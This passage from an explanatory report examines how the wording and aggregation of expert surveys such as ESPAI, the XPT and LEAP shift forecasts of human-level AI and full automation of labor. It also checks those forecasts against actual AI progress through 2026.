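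The gap is not confined to the middle of the curve. A smooth curve through the fixed-probabilities medians gives HLMI about a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40, where the fixed-years group said 10%, 30% and 50%. The two sets of answers also have different shapes. Between 20 and 50 years out, the fixed-probabilities medians imply an average hazard of 5.4% a year, more than double the rate for the first five years. The fixed-years medians imply a hazard of 1.7% a year between 20 and 40 years out, which is lower than in the decade before. (These are medians of separate answers, so they need not describe any one person's beliefs.)

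For FAOL, a 10% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 70 years don't contradict each other, because both could lie on one curve. It is cleaner to compare when each group reached 10%, which was at 50 years with the fixed-years wording and 40 years with the other. The fixed-years questions about FAOL stopped at 50 years, when the median was still only 10%, so the raw answers cannot show when that group would have reached 50%. The last horizon for HLMI is 40 years rather than 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept the shorter horizon for consistency.

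The same thing happens with ordinary jobs. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2043 machines would be able to do everything a retail salesperson does. About 85% of the other group put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

The 2016 survey showed the same effect as the 2023 one. Grace (2017), who leads the survey, reported in *Some survey results!* that the 2016 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away when asked to name a year, but gave it only a 30% chance when asked about 40 years. The team had seen the same pattern in trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small paid tasks, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. It also affects older results, because earlier surveys had asked people to name the year. At a 2011 conference, for example, 35 participants gave the years by which they expected human-level AI with 10%, 50% and 90% probability,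 and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives their median 50% date as 2050. They might well have given a probability below 50% if they had been asked how likely it was by 2050.

### Why naming a year might lower the probability

People tend to pay too little attention to how long a period a forecasting question covers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe tests of this by the psychologist Barbara Mellers during the Good Judgment Project. In early 2012, ordinary forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Those answers imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Few people can have believed that, so they probably judged how shaky the government looked and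 reported that feeling as a probability, whatever the deadline.

Superforecasters gave a probability of 15% for three months and 24% for six. At a constant hazard rate, 15% over three months implies 28% over six, which is close to their answer.

If people neglect the horizon, their cumulative curve should be too flat, with probabilities that are too high for near dates and too low for distant ones. In the HLMI answers, the fixed-years group gave much lower probabilities than the other group at 40 years, as expected, but it also gave lower ones at 10 years, where horizon neglect should have produced higher ones. ESPAI respondents also saw all three horizons together, which makes the passage of time hard to ignore, and their median answer rose fivefold from the first to the last. Horizon neglect may contribute, but something else must be lowering the fixed-years group's probabilities across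 the whole curve or raising the other group's.

A survey on a different subject shows the flattening more clearly. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to feel and perceive from a point of view of their own. Each person saw one of the same two kinds of question. In the raw answers from the public, the fixed-years group gave a 30% chance by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point in 2030 and the 90% point in 2075. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports no significant difference between the wordings in the median forecast, because the fixed-years curve starts higher and finishes lower, and the two cross near the middle.

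Those answers also point to a fault in the fixed-probabilities wording. Respondents can name the year when the chance reaches 90% only if they think it ever will. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and anyone who believes that has no 90% date to give. Dreksler and colleagues did not offer "never" as an answer to the fixed-probabilities questions, and they warn that this may have made the dates earlier. ESPAI respondents could type "never", and some did, but the question did not prompt them to. At least 85% of ESPAI respondents gave a 90% date for HLMI no more than 100 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's two-step question about AGI before 2100 avoids this problem.

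Some participants misunderstood the question. Cumulative probabilities can't fall as the horizon lengthens, but 206 participants in 2023 gave probabilities that did. Others gave three numbers that added up to 100, as if they were dividing a single total among the three periods. The team removed these answers only when the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who made this mistake but always gave rising numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, would have stayed in the data with late probabilities that were much too low, and nobody knows how many people did this.

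The choice of dates can matter too. Psychologists have found that people who spread probability over a list of intervals tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so they give a period more probability when it is divided into more intervals. Horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four parts, and equal shares would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The HLMI answers were below all three, so this habit can't explain why the fixed-years dates were late. It may even have made them earlier. If so, a survey that named 5, 10 and 20 years would get higher probabilities at 20 years than ESPAI did. ESPAI's results can't test this because it has always used the same horizons.

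In experiments by Kriti Jain and colleagues (2013), people who first made forecasts for some nearer dates gave wider ranges for a distant one, and those ranges contained the truth more often. People's ranges are usually too narrow, and the fixed-probabilities group may likewise have placed its 90% date too close to its 50% date. This would explain some of the disagreement about the distant future, but it has no obvious bearing on the 50% date.

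### Asking about tasks or asking about occupations

A second experiment in ESPAI had a larger effect. Respondents were also randomly assigned either the question about HLMI, which concerns every *task*, or the one about FAOL, which concerns every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. But Grace and colleagues, combining both kinds of question, put the 50% date at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

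The 2023 forecasts put the automation of occupations 69 years after the automation of tasks, which is the wrong order. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The raw medians show the same order. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median date for a 50% chance was 50 years later for occupations than for tasks in both 2016 and 2023. Among those given fixed years in 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. No AI researcher was asked both questions, so the contradiction is in the group's answers rather than any individual's.

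Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. The two questions differ in several ways, any of which might be responsible.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". People may also take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although the question asks only whether automation is feasible. When the FAOL questions asked respondents to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science. These jobs involve little physical work, which counts slightly against the first explanation, although respondents may have been thinking of their own profession.

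Before giving a date for full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the job they expected to be automated last. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were not asked about these jobs first. Someone who has just answered "80 years" for one job is unlikely to answer "20 years" for all jobs.

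People tend to think an event more likely when a question spells out the ways it could happen, an effect called unpacking. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. Full automation fails if machines can't replace people in even one job, so each job on a list, such as surgeon or AI researcher, reminds people of another way it could fail. The phrase "every task" covers the same obstacles without naming any.

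Answers to the task questions give some support for this. In 2023, respondents put the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, and the 50% date for HLMI 24 years away. The three-year gap is small, but the order is impossible because a single task cannot take longer than all tasks together. Neither question mentions occupations, so a concrete, difficult example seems to produce a later date than an abstract description that includes it, although the wording of the two questions also differs in other ways.

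Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can explain a little of the gap but not most of it. The fixed-years answers for a 50-year period were at least 50% for HLMI, since the median had reached 50% by year 40, and 10% for FAOL. For the assumption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to see at least an 80% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation altogether in that period, and few AI researchers are that pessimistic.

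The 69-year gap can't yet be divided among these explanations, but changing one thing at a time would separate them. A survey could include the sentence about disruption in both questions or in neither. It could also give some FAOL respondents no list of jobs and some HLMI respondents a list of tasks. If a list of easy jobs delays the date as much as a list of hard ones, the number of obstacles matters. If only the hard list delays it, people are anchoring on the hardest case. The survey could then ask respondents whether they had been thinking of physical work or of actual layoffs. None of this would be difficult or expensive for a survey that pays thousands of people $50 each.

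Respondents' views on their own fields fit the earlier date, 2047, better than the later one. The team asked how long each person had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 for HLMI and much less than the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition or computer vision, is much easier than doing every task, so this is a weak reason to prefer 2047.

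### From three answers to one date

The years 2047 and 2116 come from a calculation that combines respondents' answers in several steps. Adamczewski's reanalysis shows which of those steps matter.

The team first cleaned the data. It removed incomplete answers and ones with falling probabilities, read "2033" as 10 years where someone had typed a calendar year, and recorded "never" as 100 million years. It then fitted a curve to each person's three points. It used the gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves that two numbers control, one for the shape and one for the scale. The computer picks the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared errors,

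Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the person gave and p̂ᵢ is the height of the curve at the same date.

The median answers for HLMI are a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers well, reaching the three probabilities at about 5, 20 and 53 years. But a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it cannot match every set of three points. Suppose someone else also gives 5 and 20 years, but puts the 90% point 500 years away because they think HLMI will be extremely hard if it doesn't come soon. The same curve now reaches 90% more than four centuries too early, but this adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, because the curve gives nearly 100% at year 500 where the person said 90%.

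Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 5,000 to 1. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. A better measure of error is the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

which grows quickly when a curve is nearly certain of something the person doubted. Adamczewski's preferred solution was to drop the gamma distribution and draw a smooth curve through all three points exactly. After all that, the combined result hardly moved, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The individual curves are a poor guide to what some people believe, but the fitting is not what puts HLMI in 2047.

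How the curves are combined matters much more. The published method averages everyone's probability for each future year. Averaging the dates instead would give a useless answer. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean time to a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years because a handful of people wrote "never", while the median is 70 years.

The median is the obvious alternative, and it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Suppose three experts give a milestone chances of 0%, 10% and 80% by 2040, and 20%, 90% and 100% by 2100. The mean rises from 30% to 70%, while the median rises from 10% to 90%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so its curve is steeper and implies more certainty about the date. In the ESPAI data, this pattern appears for every milestone Adamczewski examined. The median is especially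 awkward for FAOL in 2080 and 2100, because many respondents give probabilities near 0%, many near 100% and few in between.

The published 10% date for FAOL is 2037, but the median person in the fixed-probabilities group put it at 2063, 40 years away. The averaged curve reaches 10% earlier because a minority think full automation is close.

A third method, which many forecasting researchers recommend, averages the odds instead of the probabilities. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds from all *n* people (the *n*th root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability. If one expert says 10% and a second lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while this method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the second expert has good reasons for the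 lower estimate, but it is a mistake if that expert is just overconfident.

The method fails in ESPAI because a single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero, however many others disagree, and many respondents answer 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones first, but the result then depended heavily on the cut-off. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as this method with every probability below 10% raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%. Those changes discard a lot of information, since the survey asks half its respondents for the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

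Adamczewski then pooled the task and occupation answers with equal weight, treating them as two attempts at one question, and took the median.

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL rather than 2116.)

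The 80% date in the last row is earlier than both of the others. Mixing an early forecast with a late one cannot produce that by itself. The cause is the switch to the median, which ignores how far the most sceptical respondents are from the rest. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". Anyone who wants a 10% or 90% date and thinks the outlying experts might be right has good reason to stay with the mean.

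A better argument for pooling is that readers will remember one date, and they have been choosing the earlier one. Among the first 20 articles citing the survey on Google Scholar, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still leads with the HLMI date, 2047, though it later warns that other framings give substantially different results.

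The 2073 date still depends on wording, because it is an average over the two definitions and two kinds of question that AI Impacts happened to use. Adding a third version of the occupations question, and weighting each version equally, would make the date later. The pooled analysis shows the disagreement among experts well. By 2048, the middle half of the individual curves range from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The narrow bands in the published charts show how precisely the survey measured the *average* curve, not the spread of individual curves. A band containing 95% of those would fill nearly the whole chart.

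### Who answered

ESPAI is most often criticized because only 15% of the people contacted took part. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that this is normal for such a large survey of specialists. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

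That answers the criticism that the response rate was unusual, but it doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond agree with those who did. The results could be biased if people's views on AI affected their decision to take part, but several facts count against this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The $50 payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to respond, and a pilot had shown that it raised the response rate substantially. Of those who started, 95% finished, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the sample.

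The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the date people gave for HLMI, but education did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they were somewhat under-represented. Correcting for that would move the overall date earlier by perhaps a year.

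AI Impacts accepts that some bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. Its best check excluded everyone who had thought even moderately about the social effects of advanced AI, and the median probability of human extinction was still 5%. The *FAQ* includes no similar check for the dates, so the case against serious bias is good but less complete for timelines.

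Selection bias can't explain the wording effects, because the survey assigned questions at random after people had agreed to take part. The kind of person who answers AI surveys was therefore equally common in each group. Selection might make 2043 and 2063 both too early, or both too late, but it can't produce the twenty-year gap between them.

### Which wording to trust

No study shows which wording gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know, so they give the two kinds of question equal weight. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but it does not make the 2047 date more reliable than the answers averaged to produce it.

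Many respondents may not have had a date in mind. The survey took a median of 16 minutes and covered much more than timelines, so people were probably forming their estimates as they answered. Adamczewski notes that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. Wording can have a far larger effect on questions about other topics. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI would wipe out humanity fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" answer. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that nobody knows whether the smaller numbers are more accurate.

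The accuracy of the two wordings can in principle be compared, because ESPAI used both to ask about 39 narrower tasks, most of which respondents expected within ten years. As those dates pass, someone can compare the two groups' accuracy. But if AI has moved faster than researchers expected, the fixed-probabilities group will do better on nearly every task simply because its dates are earlier, so the 39 results won't be independent evidence for its wording. A fairer test would use both wordings to ask similar people about many unrelated events, some of which arrive early and some late. That test would still cover only a few years, and the two HLMI curves are furthest apart at 40 years.

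## Forecasting panels and tournaments checked against AI progress

Compared with respondents to a one-off survey, participants in forecasting tournaments and standing panels spend longer on each answer, give reasons for it and forecast many near-term events, so researchers can check their accuracy within a few years. The checks so far show that AI progressed faster than most groups expected, but it is much less clear what that means for the date of AGI.

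### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score yet

An organiser can encourage accurate forecasts about next year by scoring them when the year is over and paying the winners, but this doesn't work for questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design paper for new tournaments, proposed keeping strict scoring for short-term questions while experimenting with other approaches to long-term ones.

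Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If a forecaster predicts that another group's median answer will be *r*, and it turns out to be *m*, the penalty can be (r − m)². The organiser can calculate this as soon as the other group has answered. If that group is well informed and trying to be right, thinking hard about the question is also a good way to predict its median.

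The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement. Someone who believes a risk is 30% but expects the others to say 5% does best by predicting 5%, even if the others are all missing something. A tournament can ask for both numbers, but it rewards only the prediction of what the others will say.

Another method is to find near-term proxy questions whose answers would change people's minds about the distant future. Suppose someone gives a long-run outcome a 20% chance and thinks there is a 25% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign would raise their estimate to 50%, its absence has to lower it to 10%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average today's 20%. A good proxy question could plausibly go either way and would change the estimate a lot.

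The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most. Finding such questions makes a disagreement easier to test, but it still relies on people correctly predicting how they would react to the answers.

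### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's largest test of these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasons before settling on their final forecasts.

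The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is close to the group's median will predict it well without knowing anything extra about the world.

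Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Several described practical difficulties in comments on the announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

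The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The XPT's expert results therefore reflect the views of specialists who were willing to spend months on the exercise.

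#### The questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them were about what AI could do. Three of these were about performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

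| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. For each of the four outcomes, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios together gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But this treats the outcomes as independent, when the same advance in language models led to all four. If they count as one surprise, it is fairer to use the typical ratio for a single question, which is a little under 3 to 1.

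Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

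The AI results show that people who are very good at forecasting politics a year ahead can be badly wrong about AI two or three years ahead, but not that experts forecast better in general or that forecasters always underestimate technology.

In the institute's comparison, individual participants also failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Both groups of participants, who had spent months on the subject, still easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

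#### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

One purpose of the XPT was to test whether forecasters who are accurate about the next few years agree about the rest of the century. If they did, their long-range views would deserve extra weight. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk, and none was statistically significant.

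The simpler explanation for this is that participants who were most and least worried about AI made similar short-range forecasts, though it could also mean that short-range skill is no help at long range. The two camps had shown "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two camps make the same predictions for 2024, we can't use the results for 2024 to judge which is right about 2100. The most and least accurate groups were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy. Finally, the comparison used estimates of risk, which bear only indirectly on timelines because someone can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe.

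### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, asks many more questions about AI than the XPT did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each superforecaster either finished in the top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

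For most quantities, panellists give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles. Researchers can use these to split the variance of the pooled forecast into the average variance within each panellist's forecast and the variance between panellists' central estimates. Murphy and colleagues found that the two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. A chart of the central estimates alone therefore leaves out about half of the variance, and its standard deviation is about 70% of the pooled forecast's.

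Most LEAP questions have deadlines in 2026 or later, but actual results have already reached the levels predicted in several forecasts. The outcomes below come partly from Todd, a LEAP panellist, and partly from the institute.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems that might take a mathematics PhD student days | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
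| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% task-completion horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The list makes the panel look worse than it should because it was made before the forecasts' deadlines. If someone forecasts a score of 75% by 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 proves the forecast too low, but a low score in 2026 can't prove it too high. Checking early can therefore only reveal forecasts that were too cautious, and even a perfectly calibrated panel would show a run of such errors. But these errors are more serious because they are large, with two 2030 forecasts reached about four or five years early. The XPT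 errors on AI were also on the cautious side, and the deadlines for those questions had passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* took the LiveCodeBench result as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test set had only 15 problems. The earlier leading models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The best single model's score did rise from 7% to 33%, but a set of 15 problems can exaggerate how sudden the improvement was.

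Todd blames some of his errors on thinking about scores in percentage points instead of odds. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that a year early. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but it doubles the odds of solving a problem. AI went from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, which is five doublings of the odds. The rise from 40% to 94% by September 2026 took four and a half more. A forecaster who added another 38 percentage points for 2026 would have expected about 78% by the end of that year.

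#### What the 2050 date means

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an overall median near 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year.

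These results are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and say that if it arrives this century, the chance that it does so by 2050 is 20%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The real error is probably smaller, since people who are confident that AGI will arrive this century also tend to expect it earlier.

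The date also depends on the panel's opinion, since the question is when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. They could easily disagree for years about whether a system meets the definition. They might also agree too early, if they accept an impressive system before anyone has tested it across all the occupations the definition covers.

#### Criticism of the scenario question

LEAP's first wave asked about three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow one was demanding. In that scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario had progress stalling, and the critic feared that respondents would therefore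 treat a lot of progress as the minimum.

One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the *best match*, so someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". The author also said that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. These points are reasonable but don't rule out the effect. Experiments on ESPAI have shown how much wording can change an answer, and the only way to measure the effect here would be to give some panellists a different set of scenarios.

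A second objection was about how the institute reported the answers. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability that "rapid" will win. Suppose one forecaster sees a 30% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that only 10% will. The expected share is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. Another forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate and that 31% of the panel will still call it rapid. Both forecasters give the same answer, but the second sees no chance that "rapid" will win.

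The author at first defended the use of probabilities as "intersubjective resolution", in which a panel's later judgement stands in for an outcome that nobody can measure directly. The institute then corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this fault because it asks for the probability that agreement will pass 50%, although the answer is still about what the panel will think.

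Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has made a related complaint about the fifth wave, which covered when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the full report "tells a very different story from the summary". The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sensible for any panel whose results mostly reach people as a single number.

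### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected AGI soon

The groups discussed so far mostly put AGI decades away, but half of the 421 respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, expected HLMI by 2030. They came mainly through its newsletter and social media posts. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, although most of those had five years or less. The survey asked them to forecast where several AI measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results.

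| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
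| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Roughly a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on average across the benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it.

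Some of that accuracy came from late information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high. The respondents also forecast only a year ahead, while XPT participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release and had to look two or three years ahead.

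They did much worse on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains only a small part of the error. Revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year, which even people who expected HLMI by 2030 had not predicted.

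They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). Nearly all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison doesn't cover people who think it is a century away. It does show that people can forecast next year's benchmarks well and still expect HLMI at quite different dates.

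A possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that some people have long timelines because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close HLMI is. This is consistent with an earlier Open Philanthropy study, which found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but not on other indicators of AI progress.

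### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest recorded miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in ESPAI when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054.

Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems: whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they can sometimes "blow up". The work took a then-unreleased model 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).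 Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that it involved about 10,000 AI agents and cost an estimated $10 million or more in computing and electricity. The same article says that by early December, AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the problems, but the prizes remained unclaimed.

LEAP's panel did better than the ESPAI respondents, but on an easier question. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, *or substantially help to solve*, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The Brier scores for those three probabilities are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49, so most of the panel will beat someone who said 50%. But because the deadline was 2040, these scores would be the same if the proof had come in 2039, so they don't penalise experts for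 expecting it more than ten years too late.

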